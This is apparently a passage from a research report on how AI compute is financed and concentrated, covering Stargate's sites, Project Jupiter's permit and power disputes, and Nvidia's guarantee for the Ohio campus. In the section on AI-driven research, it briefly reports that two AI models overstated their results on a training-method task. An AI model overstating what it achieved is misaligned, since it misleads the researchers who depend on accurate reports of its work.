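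Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in the company, buy its models and sell competing ones (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could put their own need for compute first, and could learn about its plans from what it orders.

The terms of Anthropic's funding show how much influence its funders have. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. At that rate, an unpaid debt grows by more than half in five years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%. Suppliers can also help a customer without lending to it, as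 Nvidia does with its guarantee for the Ohio campus.

Such deals favour concentration because suppliers have the most reason to finance the developers that will buy the most from them. The deals can also exclude competitors. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in rival developers. But Korinek and Vipra note that close ties between supplier and customer can lower prices, because two separate companies would each add a profit margin. Close ties also protect a supplier that builds something for one customer, because the customer could otherwise demand a discount after the supplier had spent the money.

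Cross-investment also makes the industry more fragile. If a developer fails, its supplier loses both a customer and an investment. Sales that a supplier helped to finance are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay from their own earnings.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which developers use better models to build the next ones faster. They argue that the leader pulls away only as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company's core business plan is to close this loop, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

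In 2026 tests, AI systems could do much of the engineering in AI research but were poor at the research itself. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

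These results are evidence against a loop that already runs without people. They are compatible with a weaker loop, in which faster engineering lets the same researchers try more ideas. Whether this weaker loop widens a developer's lead depends on who has the tools. When a developer sells the model that its own staff use, competitors' engineers speed up too, so the developer's advantage lasts only from internal deployment to release. Faster engineers also need more compute for their experiments, so developers that already have a lot of it would probably gain the most.

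### How long can the leaders outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and because newer chips do more per watt, its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year. The world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if this continued, starting from a joint share of 20% for the two developers:

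share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. A few months later it would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

The illustration assumes that both growth rates stay constant, although each rests on only a year or two of data. The result is sensitive to these rates. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, doubling their share would take four and a half years. Epoch AI estimates the starting share at 15% to 20%, and at 15% the developers would need almost three and a half years to reach 40%. The calculation also assumes that other owners will rent out their chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, so two outside developers could not use 84%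 of it unless those companies let them use at least half of theirs. The limit could therefore come sooner than the arithmetic suggests.

Near the limit, the leaders can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the total, so their growth must slow to the industry's rate unless the whole industry speeds up. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as chips become cheaper. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

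Progress would continue during a slowdown, because constant spending still adds chips each year and researchers can make better use of those they have. But the leaders would compete differently, because each could grow faster than the industry only by taking share from the other or from the remaining users.

### Forces against concentration

Large buyers try not to depend on one supplier. Anthropic spent years writing software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can move some of that work if one supplier raises its prices. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" the company, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Large firms can switch suppliers more easily because a small developer can rarely afford to adapt its software to four kinds of chip.

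Suppliers have the same reason to want several customers. A cloud company that depended on one developer would have to accept that developer's prices and might fail with it. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and SpaceX has agreed to supply its competitor Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Such deals keep several developers in business but do little for smaller developers that don't interest suppliers.

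Matching an existing model also becomes cheaper over time. Better training techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Followers can save more by skipping experiments the leader has shown to be unnecessary, and some companies avoid training costs altogether by using open-weight models.

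But spending at the frontier has also roughly tripled each year. If both trends hold, this year's best model costs three times as much as last year's, which a follower can now match for a third of its original cost. A developer with a ninth of the leader's budget could therefore stay about one year behind, provided its budget also tripled every year. With a flat budget, it would fall another six months behind each year.

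## What has Stargate built, and who controls it?

By December 2026 Stargate had one working campus in the United States, at Abilene in Texas, and six more sites where crews were building or clearing land. Together the seven would come close to the promised 10 GW, but only about a tenth of that capacity was running. Ownership is split among several companies. OpenAI decides what the computers do, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, and separate developers put up the buildings. Public officials have invested nothing in the chips, but those in New Mexico have delayed a campus by refusing land and questioning permits.

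### From a joint venture to separate contracts

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank beside him. The partners said it would be a new company, with its first equity coming from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank would manage its finances and OpenAI its operations. The partners promised to spend $500 billion in total and said they would start spending the first $100 billion immediately.

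The federal government put in no money and took no stake. It provided publicity and a promise of quick permits, and Trump offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing at the first campus to May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement.

The joint company never built the sites. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed on their own to add 4.5 GW of capacity, a deal worth more than $300 billion according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Five more sites followed in September, and later one in Michigan. Oracle supplies the computing at five of the seven sites and SoftBank at the other two.

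Each site has its own developer and investors. For Abilene alone, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists OpenAI, Oracle, the developers Lancium and Crusoe, and the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Usually, a developer borrows money to construct the buildings, Oracle leases them and installs the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. The partners can therefore drop, delay or renegotiate one site without affecting the others, and no single company is accountable for the full $500 billion.

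### The seven sites

The table below shows each site's facility power, calculated as 1.4 times IT power where Epoch AI gives only IT power. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene date from November 2026. Those for the next three sites come from its *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, all updated in July. The most recent figures for the last three sites are from April. The table leaves out the campus planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Stargate projects abroad.

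| Site | Developer | Chip owner | User | Planned power | Running | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | 0.9 to 1.2 GW | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.0 GW | None | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack and BorderPlex | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.45 GW | None | End of 2028 |
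| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | None | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.3 GW | None | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.4 GW | None | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | OpenAI | Under 0.3 GW | None | Unknown |

The planned capacity totals 9.5 to 10 GW, of which 9% to 12% is running. Lordstown is mainly a server factory, and in April Epoch AI saw cleared land there but no large data centre under construction.

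Most of the completion dates are cautious guesses. For Shackelford, Epoch AI took the construction dates in state filings and added six months for installing and testing equipment, which puts completion of the first building in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Bisnow had reported that the developer expected to finish in 2026. Milam would be finished at the start of 2028 at the usual pace of such projects, but Epoch AI chose the end of that year because delays are more likely than early finishes. For Project Jupiter, it added a year to the date in a stormwater permit.

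Epoch AI's cost estimates make it possible to check the $500 billion. They are $31.2 billion for Abilene, $53.0 billion for Shackelford, $66.3 billion for Project Jupiter and $32.5 billion for Milam. Dividing each by the site's IT power gives the same result, about $37.9 million per megawatt, so the four numbers are really one assumption applied four times. If it holds for the other three sites as well:

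7 GW of IT power × $38 billion per GW ≈ $265 billion

This is little more than half of the $500 billion announced at the White House, although the sites nearly reach the announced 10 GW. The $500 billion may include later generations of chips, power plants or further sites, or it may have been a round number. Stargate's working equipment accounts for about $31 billion of it at most, excluding what the builders have already spent on unfinished sites.

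### How much of Abilene is running

The Abilene campus has eight nearly identical buildings. Each has about 103 MW of IT power and holds chips equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. Counting the buildings in use therefore gives the campus's capacity, but it is hard to tell from above whether a finished building contains working computers.

The first version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, mistakenly put the running capacity at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked complete in satellite images from March. On 22 April, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was in operation. This matches the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW of facility power, so Epoch AI halved its figure the next day. The March images showed far fewer cars parked beside the third and fourth buildings than beside the first two, which suggests that crews had not yet got the third and fourth working.

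The best-supported figure is now 618 MW, across six of the eight buildings. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's leaders, gave this figure on the company's earnings call of 10 September and said that Oracle had delivered those six buildings to its customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready.

Epoch AI's November figure of 824 MW assumes that the last two buildings have since opened. Epoch AI reasons that the eighth building looked in March the way the third had looked the previous September, and that the third opened seven months later. But its timeline now has the third building opening in late May, after eight months, which would put the eighth building's opening in late November. Oracle has given no date. The full campus could plausibly be open by December, but only three-quarters of it is confirmed.

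Even so, 824 MW would make Abilene the third-largest known AI data centre by IT power, according to Epoch AI. The two larger ones are SpaceX's Colossus 2, now estimated at 1,246 MW, and Amazon's campus in Indiana. Abilene's computing capacity, equivalent to a million H100 chips, would be about a twentieth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

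OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but in early 2026 it dropped the plan and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Oracle disputed the press reports about this. Later events partly support both accounts. Microsoft agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW site, so the expansion for OpenAI did end, but Oracle kept delivering the original eight buildings.

OpenAI could walk away because the extra capacity was still only planned. Losing OpenAI did the developer little harm because another customer was ready to take its place. This is some evidence that a developer could find a new tenant for a data centre built for OpenAI if OpenAI stopped paying. But it is only one site, and Microsoft took it when compute was scarce. Finding tenants would be much harder if several gigawatts came free at once, perhaps because demand for AI had fallen.

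The space OpenAI gave up went to another leading company that uses very large amounts of compute, so the change did not spread capacity more widely.

### Project Jupiter: the bonds and the promises

The largest site in the table is in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, near the Mexican border. Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to Blue Owl, and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing four buildings there on 1,400 acres. Oracle has an 18-year lease, according to the data-centre tracker Cleanview, and OpenAI is the final customer.

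In September 2025, the commissioners of Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for the project. Such bonds are issued in the county's name, but the company must repay them, and the county owes nothing if the project fails. In New Mexico, the company's main benefit is an exemption from property tax while the bonds last. State representative Micaela Lara Cadena complained that residents had known of the proposal for less than a month (Michigan Public, 2026). She also objected to adding a large user of water during a drought. Albuquerque Journal's *Environmental group sues county over Project Jupiter financing* describes a lawsuit that accuses the commissioners of violating the state's open meetings law before the vote.

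In return for the exemption, the project will pay the county and its schools $12 million a year for 30 years. Each year's payment is about 0.02% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the site. An ordinary property tax at a rate of 0.1% would bring in $66 million in the first year, though that revenue would shrink as the chips lost value.

Oracle uses a broader measure in *Project Jupiter Will Bring More Than $4.7 Billion to New Mexico* (2026), counting tax revenue, bond payments, community programmes and other economic activity over up to 30 years. Taxes and bond payments make up about $1.6 billion of the total. Nearly all the rest, $3.1 billion, is activity that consultants calculated with an economic model. Oracle expects the project to support 7,000 construction jobs and 1,500 permanent jobs. By July, it had paid 80% of a promised $50 million for local water systems. In all its projections,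 Oracle assumes that the state will approve the air permit and that the pipeline will go ahead.

### Project Jupiter: a campus without power

The original design had two private power grids running on gas turbines, with diesel generators for backup. Generating power on site avoids the long wait for a large grid connection, but it requires an air permit and a supply of gas. The developers had trouble with both. ConstructConnect, a construction-industry publisher, reports that staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected to the gas pipeline company's April application because it lacked documents on historic preservation, which put the project's fast-track federal approval at risk. Oracle withdrew the applications for the gas plants' air permits on 27 April 2026.

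Oracle replaced the turbines with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Oracle expects this to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 92%, and says that cooling and power together will use about as much water a year as nine households. If these estimates are right, the improvements are large. But the fuel cells still run on natural gas and emit carbon dioxide, so the new design needed the same pipeline and a new air permit.

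The pipeline, called Green Chile, would run for 17 miles and supply nearly all the gas for the campus's fuel cells. It would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, equivalent to about 5 GW. The fuel cells would convert roughly half of that into electricity, or 2.5 GW, which is almost exactly what the campus needs.

Part of the pipeline's route crosses land that New Mexico holds in trust, and Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected land commissioner, refused permission in March 2026. In May, Oracle warned the federal energy regulator that "time is of the essence". Garcia Richard refused again on 15 July, when the pipeline company asked her to reconsider. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) quotes her view that the project offered "no significant benefits for state lands" and placed an "extreme" burden on water and other resources. In August,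 the pipeline company postponed the opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027.

The air permit also stalled. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, complained to the state's Supreme Court that the hearing officer had moved the public hearing to an earlier date and refused its requests for evidence. The court paused the proceedings on 23 August (Searchlight New Mexico, *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*). The state's attorney general sided with the group, arguing that state agencies had cut corners for the project (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions*). On 17 September the judges unanimously rejected the challenge and let the proceedings resume (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

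### What Oracle's force majeure notice covered

A week later, news came out that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party from some of its obligations when events beyond its control interfere. Many investors took the notice as a sign that Oracle wanted to leave, and its shares fell about 4%.

BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which a person familiar with the contract says Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent while the campus is under construction and a higher one once it is complete. The notice only lets Oracle pay the lower rent for longer if a lack of power delays the opening planned for 2028. Blue Owl would still get the higher rent for the full agreed period, but starting later.

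The source's numbers suggest how little was at stake for Blue Owl. It has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% a year on it during construction, rising to about 11% afterwards:

$3 billion × (11% − 9%) = $60 million a year

Oracle also has to cover the cost of the project's debt. The delay matters more to Oracle because it cannot earn money from OpenAI at a campus without electricity. Getting the power was Oracle's responsibility under the contract, so its claim presumably depends on showing that regulators caused the delay.

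Oracle maintained that the project was on schedule and that the company was not leaving it, as Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* also reported. A notice about a possible delay is consistent with both claims, and a pipeline that opened in February 2027 could still serve a campus due in 2028.

The schedule looked less secure over the following weeks. By mid-October the permit process faced another delay, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). In November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the public hearing on the air permit. According to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), the developers had never asked for a delay before, and the buildings already standing still had no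 power.

### The county turns to its contract

Doña Ana County had supported the project with the bonds, and the bond agreements later gave the county a way to pressure the companies. The project had committed to generating its own electricity, but Oracle then proposed connecting it to the local utility, El Paso Electric. On 27 October the county commissioners voted 5–0 to authorise a formal notice that this might breach the agreements (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*).

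Oracle's *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026) describes the connection as a small substation, the size used to serve homes, mainly for powering the office building and for starting up and testing equipment. It could also provide limited backup in an emergency. A connection of that size could not run even one of the data centre's buildings. The county's concern is still understandable while the pipeline and the air permit are both unsettled, because the grid is the obvious alternative if the gas doesn't come.

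New Mexico News Port's *Project Jupiter ‘out of compliance’, say Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff* quotes a county commissioner who was still waiting for documents from Stack, Bloom, OpenAI and Oracle. The board's chair, Manuel Sanchez, had voted for the bonds but said the county now had to make the companies comply. A notice of a potential breach is a first step, and the county has not shown that Oracle broke the agreements.

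Other Stargate sites have met opposition too. Lordstown has banned any further data centres, and residents of Saline Township are fighting the Michigan campus. So far, opponents have delayed construction but have not stopped it at any of the seven sites. Their success in New Mexico came from particular officials who controlled something the project needed, such as a strip of land.

### Oracle's bet on one customer

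Oracle has taken on much of Stargate's risk. It buys the chips for five of the seven sites and leases the buildings on long terms, and one customer is meant to pay for it all. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the five sites would cost about $220 billion, though developers pay for part of this and recover it through rent.

Oracle cannot pay its share out of profits alone. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion within the year, about half of it as debt. It also has obligations that look like rent but work much like debt. At Project Jupiter, for example, it has to keep paying even if the campus is idle.

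The agreement with OpenAI looks profitable on paper. The four Oracle sites after Abilene have about 5 GW of IT power between them, so the 4.5 GW in the contract probably refers to IT power as well. On that reading:

revenue: $300 billion ÷ 4.5 GW ≈ $67 billion per GW

capital cost: about $38 billion per GW

The difference of $29 billion per gigawatt has to cover electricity, staff, interest and the landlords' profits before Oracle earns anything. That difference also depends on OpenAI paying in full. OpenAI reportedly has about five years to spend the $300 billion, or $60 billion a year. That is almost four times what it spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. To pay it, OpenAI's revenue would have to keep growing very fast, or investors would have to keep covering the shortfall.

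If OpenAI's commitment lasts five years, as reported, it will also end long before Oracle's 18-year lease in New Mexico. Oracle would then need OpenAI to renew, or another customer to take over buildings full of old chips.

Oracle has other cloud customers, but Stargate would need far more computing capacity than all of them. The five sites are meant to hold about 15 million H100-equivalents, while Oracle owned just over one million at the end of 2025. Investors already see trouble at one campus as a risk to the whole company. Oracle's shares fell by about 4% on the day the pipeline's delay became known, as they did after the force majeure notice.

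This dependence gives each company some bargaining power over the other. OpenAI can't quickly replace several gigawatts of capacity, and Oracle can't easily replace a customer of OpenAI's size. While compute is scarce, Oracle is in the stronger position because other customers would want its chips. If supply caught up with demand, OpenAI could press for lower prices, while Oracle would still owe the same debt and lease payments.

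### Who decides what

Control of Stargate is divided by the kind of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What to build, and where | OpenAI with Oracle or SoftBank, and the site's developer | Land, permits, power and lenders |
| Which chips to buy | Oracle or SoftBank, as the owner | OpenAI's needs and the supply of chips |
| What the chips run | OpenAI | The capacity delivered so far |
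| Who may use the models | OpenAI | The law |
| Whether to leave | Each party, under its own contract | Oracle cannot end its New Mexico lease |

Construction involves the most parties. The programme starts with OpenAI's demand, and the company's decision on Abilene shows that it can also send capacity elsewhere, but it cannot make a campus open on time. Garcia Richard had no say over OpenAI's models or Oracle's chips, yet her refusal helped to delay the largest site in the table. The president who announced Stargate could not overrule her on state-owned land.

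Oracle buys the chips, but OpenAI probably has a large say in what Oracle orders, because OpenAI is the only user and its software has to run on them. Once the chips are working, OpenAI alone decides how to use them and who gets the resulting models. The landlords and the county have no part in these decisions, even though the county's tax exemption helps pay for the campus.

Companies can leave a project most easily before they sign, as OpenAI did with the Abilene expansion. Oracle, by contrast, is bound to Project Jupiter whether or not the power arrives. The most important undisclosed detail is the terms on which OpenAI could leave its contract with Oracle. If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would still own the chips and could choose who used them next. The most likely customers would be companies that can pay for hundreds of megawatts at a time, such as Microsoft, which has already taken the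 site next door in Abilene.

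## What does each party give and get in the Ohio campus backed by the US government?

OpenAI's largest planned site is PORTS-Pike, a campus on and beside a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. It would give OpenAI about 8 GW of IT power by 2032, more than the seven earlier Stargate sites combined. The US government is providing part of the land and coordinating federal permits, and Japan has agreed to put $33.3 billion of state-backed money into gas power for the site. Private companies will own and run the data centre, and under the published terms no government has a say in how OpenAI uses it.

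### What each party contributes

SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre and lease it to OpenAI. When Nvidia (2026) announced the deal on 17 August, it named the US Departments of Energy and Commerce and the utility AEP Ohio as collaborators.

| Party | Contributes | Receives | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Cleaned-up federal land | A new use for an old nuclear site | Building on the federal land, but not on the private land |
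| US Department of Commerce | Help in choosing projects for Japanese funding | A US share of those projects' profits | A recommendation for funding |
| Japan | $33.3 billion for gas power | A share of the profits and lower US tariffs | Its own funding, at the risk of higher tariffs |
| SB Energy | Construction, operation and payment for grid upgrades | Rent for 20 years | Later phases, by not financing them |
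| AEP Ohio | A grid connection and a new power line | Payment for the line and a very large customer | A connection, within the rules for utilities |
| Nvidia | Chips, $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Exclusive supply for 20 years | Changes to the contracts behind its guarantee |
| OpenAI | Rent for 20 years | The use of about 8 GW of IT power | Other uses of the capacity while it pays |

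The Japanese money comes from a memorandum that the two governments signed in September 2025, in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. The US president chooses the projects, advised by a committee under the commerce secretary. Japan may decline to fund a project, but the United States can then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two countries split the profits evenly until Japan has received an agreed amount, then the United States gets 90%. The US government therefore has a financial interest in the power plants, but this gives it no share of the data centre.

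Power plants are also a small part of the total cost. According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the company could take in $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of equipment for just over half of the campus, about five times what Japan has agreed to provide.

The project also has political value for federal officials. Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, visited Cincinnati in October to promote it (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

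### The lease and the exclusive supplier

OpenAI will pay rent from its revenue and money from investors, starting only as SB Energy completes each part of the campus (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy therefore has to pay for land, buildings and power connections years before it earns anything from them. It will probably raise equity first, then take out project-finance loans, which lenders expect to be repaid from a single project's income, and may also sell bonds, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

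Lenders to such a project need to know that OpenAI can keep paying for 20 years. Nvidia argues that AI laboratories are growing faster than they can build credit records, so they cannot secure sites this large on their own. SB Energy evidently had doubts too, because its subsidiary agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed a guarantee.

In return, Nvidia gets 20 years as the site's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment. OpenAI can replace old chips, but it has to buy Nvidia's designs each time. Jon Peddie Research quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, as saying the arrangement is "subject to limited exceptions", which she did not specify. This largely shuts AMD and other competitors out of one of the world's largest planned AI sites until at least 2048. OpenAI can still bargain with Nvidia over other sites, since it already rents capacity on AMD's chips elsewhere.

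OpenAI is also an investor in SB Energy, so it owns part of its landlord. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, will become a part-owner too through its $1.5 billion investment. It is less clear who will own the chips. The guarantee allows for Nvidia to own some of the equipment in the buildings and gives it the right to enter them and remove that equipment.

### How the guarantee works

Nvidia has signed several residual-value guarantees, which are promises to pay the shortfall if a building brings in less than an agreed sum after its tenant defaults. They cover the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with a combined limit of $105 billion. Nvidia has the option to extend them to the remaining 3.75 GW.

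Nvidia (2026) attached the standard form of these guarantees to its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), after blacking out the tenant's name and many of the terms. Nvidia's obligations begin if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying, and the landlord intends to end the lease. Nvidia first has time to check that this has happened. It can then take over the lease, name another company to do so, have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can postpone the choice for up to a year while making certain payments.

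If a new lease or a sale brings in too little, Nvidia pays the difference:

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed value − amount recovered

To use invented numbers, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and a new lease recovered $40 billion, Nvidia would pay SB Energy the $20 billion difference. If the new lease recovered $60 billion or more, Nvidia would pay nothing. The actual formula is blacked out, so this example follows the general description in an earlier Nvidia filing, which Universal Asset Owners (2026) quotes.

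OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, so Nvidia could claim the $20 billion back. But Nvidia would have this claim only after OpenAI had run into trouble. If OpenAI were insolvent and paid creditors 30 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back $6 billion and lose $14 billion.

Several terms reduce Nvidia's risk. Nvidia owes nothing for a loss in value until a building is ready for service, so the guarantees take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia says its exposure then falls as OpenAI pays rent. The landlord also has to pursue the tenant's parent company and any insurance, and whatever it recovers reduces Nvidia's liability. A guarantee ends early if the tenant reaches a certain credit rating or provides a bank guarantee instead.

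Kress also said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees to partners by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The guarantees had a combined limit of $118 billion, of which the Ohio campus accounts for almost 90%.

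Nvidia could probably afford even the maximum payment in a good year, because it earned a net profit of $118 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. It also keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, so one generation of equipment for the guaranteed capacity would bring in more than the $105 billion limit:

75% × $150 billion ≈ $113 billion

However, OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak and new tenants are hard to find, so the guarantee would cost Nvidia the most when it was also selling fewer chips. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) raises the related worry that such deals could create risks for the whole financial system.

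Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier helps pay for its own sales. When reports in July suggested that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion, its shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia replies that the financing is not circular, because OpenAI will pay the lease. A guarantee is not a loan, and Nvidia is right as long as OpenAI can pay. But without the guarantee, SB Energy would not have signed the lease, and Nvidia would not have the exclusive right to supply the site. The $1.5 billion for the stake also goes directly to the company building space for Nvidia's products.

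### What is due in 2028 and what is planned for 2032

Only about a tenth of the campus is due in 2028, and this part needs the least new infrastructure. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to run largely on AEP's existing network, but does not specify whether that figure is facility power or IT power.

| | First phase | Capacity under Nvidia's guarantee | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | From 2028 | 2028 to 2030 | 2032 |
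| Capacity | 800 MW | 4.25 GW of IT power | About 8 GW of IT power |
| Buildings, if all are the same size | About 2 | About 9 | 17 |
| Power | Mostly AEP's existing network | New power plants and lines for most of it | At least 10 GW of new generation |

The permit applications cover much less than the full plan. In August the federal permitting website described two data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) cites newly filed records showing that by late October the developers had applied to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) for six buildings and a gas plant. Six buildings of equal size would hold about 2.8 GW of IT power, a little over a third of the planned total.

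Power generation is no further along. The plan calls for 9.2 GW of gas plants, but the developers are currently seeking permits for only about 2 GW. They hope to start building that project in early 2027 and operating it in the third quarter of 2028. OpenAI acknowledges that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The 800 MW therefore has a committed date and a plausible source of power, but most of the remaining capacity still has no permits or power plants.

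### What the federal fast track does

In June 2026 the federal government accepted the campus into FAST-41, a programme that coordinates permits for large infrastructure projects. The US Army Corps of Engineers leads the review. FAST-41 commits the agencies to a public timetable, which makes delays easier to see, and has them work in parallel where possible. It does not waive environmental law or guarantee approval, as Data Center Frontier explains, and each agency still decides under its own rules. The developers also still need approvals from Ohio.

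| Approval | Authority | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review and permits | Army Corps of Engineers and other agencies | Key parts due in late December 2026 |
| Water-quality certification | Ohio EPA | Application incomplete in July |
| First gas plant | Ohio Power Siting Board | Still needed in August |
| Main power line | Ohio Power Siting Board | Route chosen, approval still needed in August |

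The Ohio EPA asked for more information about wetlands, endangered species and alternatives to the plan before it would continue its review. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) had reported in June that the developer was seeking a state permit to build on private land, so federal ownership of the old plant does not exempt the rest of the campus from state control.

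In November the developer halved the area in its permit application because of concerns about cultural sites, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). The permitting process changed the plan despite federal support for the project. The smaller area may not reduce computing capacity, since the developer could place buildings closer together or use other land.

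### Who pays for the power line

AEP Ohio plans to build about 50 miles of 765-kilovolt line from a new substation in Pike County to an existing one in Gallia County. Utilities normally use lines of this voltage to move the output of large power stations across a region. AEP says it needs the line specifically for the campus, and the data centre's developer, not other customers, will pay for it, according to the company. SB Energy and SoftBank have promised at least $4.2 billion for the grid.

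Nvidia's guarantee gives this promise some support because the guaranteed value includes transmission costs. If OpenAI defaulted after the buildings were in service, Nvidia's payment would help cover what SB Energy had spent on the line. The protection may be weaker before then, since Nvidia's obligations for that period are mostly blacked out.

Other customers could still pay more for electricity itself. The first 800 MW is due in the same year as the first gas plant, and any delay to the plant would leave the campus competing for the region's existing power. Gas plants on this scale could also raise local demand for gas. SB Energy's promise to pay for grid upgrades and new lines covers neither effect.

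### The case for the campus

Supporters point out that the project would bring its own power. The planned 10 GW of new generation is roughly what the campus needs, so it would leave little for other users, but it would keep the campus from depending on existing plants. The developers are also reusing an industrial site that few other businesses would want. The Department of Energy has to clean up the old enrichment plant anyway, and the campus would use some of the cleaned-up land.

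OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. Data Center Frontier cautions that the 35,000 people would not all work there at once. In March the forecast was for more than 10,000 construction jobs and more than 2,000 permanent ones. Pike County (2026) gives the company's estimate of the average permanent salary as $110,000, which implies:

2,500 jobs × $110,000 = $275 million a year

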